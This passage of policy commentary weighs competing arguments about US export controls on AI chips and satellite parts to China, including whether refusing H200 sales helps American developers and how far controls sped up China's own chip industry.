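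Lewis concedes that controls raise a rival's costs, so he and Sanders disagree mainly about how much. The amount may differ between technologies. European companies could replace most American satellite parts within a few years, but Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Chinese companies want. In AI, Reinsch's two ways of winning also overlap. While memory is scarce, making H200s for China can delay better chips for American developers, so refusing those sales may help the Americans run faster. Refusing them also deprives Nvidia of revenue that could pay for research, and Nvidia would lose more if memory became plentiful.

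Rasser accepts that a China with its own chip industry would be more likely to surprise the United States. He replies that Beijing was never going to remain dependent on American technology, whatever Washington sold it. That is plausible, given how early Beijing began spending on semiconductors, but it doesn't settle how much the controls sped up China's effort to build its own industry. Neither Rasser nor Sanders estimates how many years the controls have gained for the United States.
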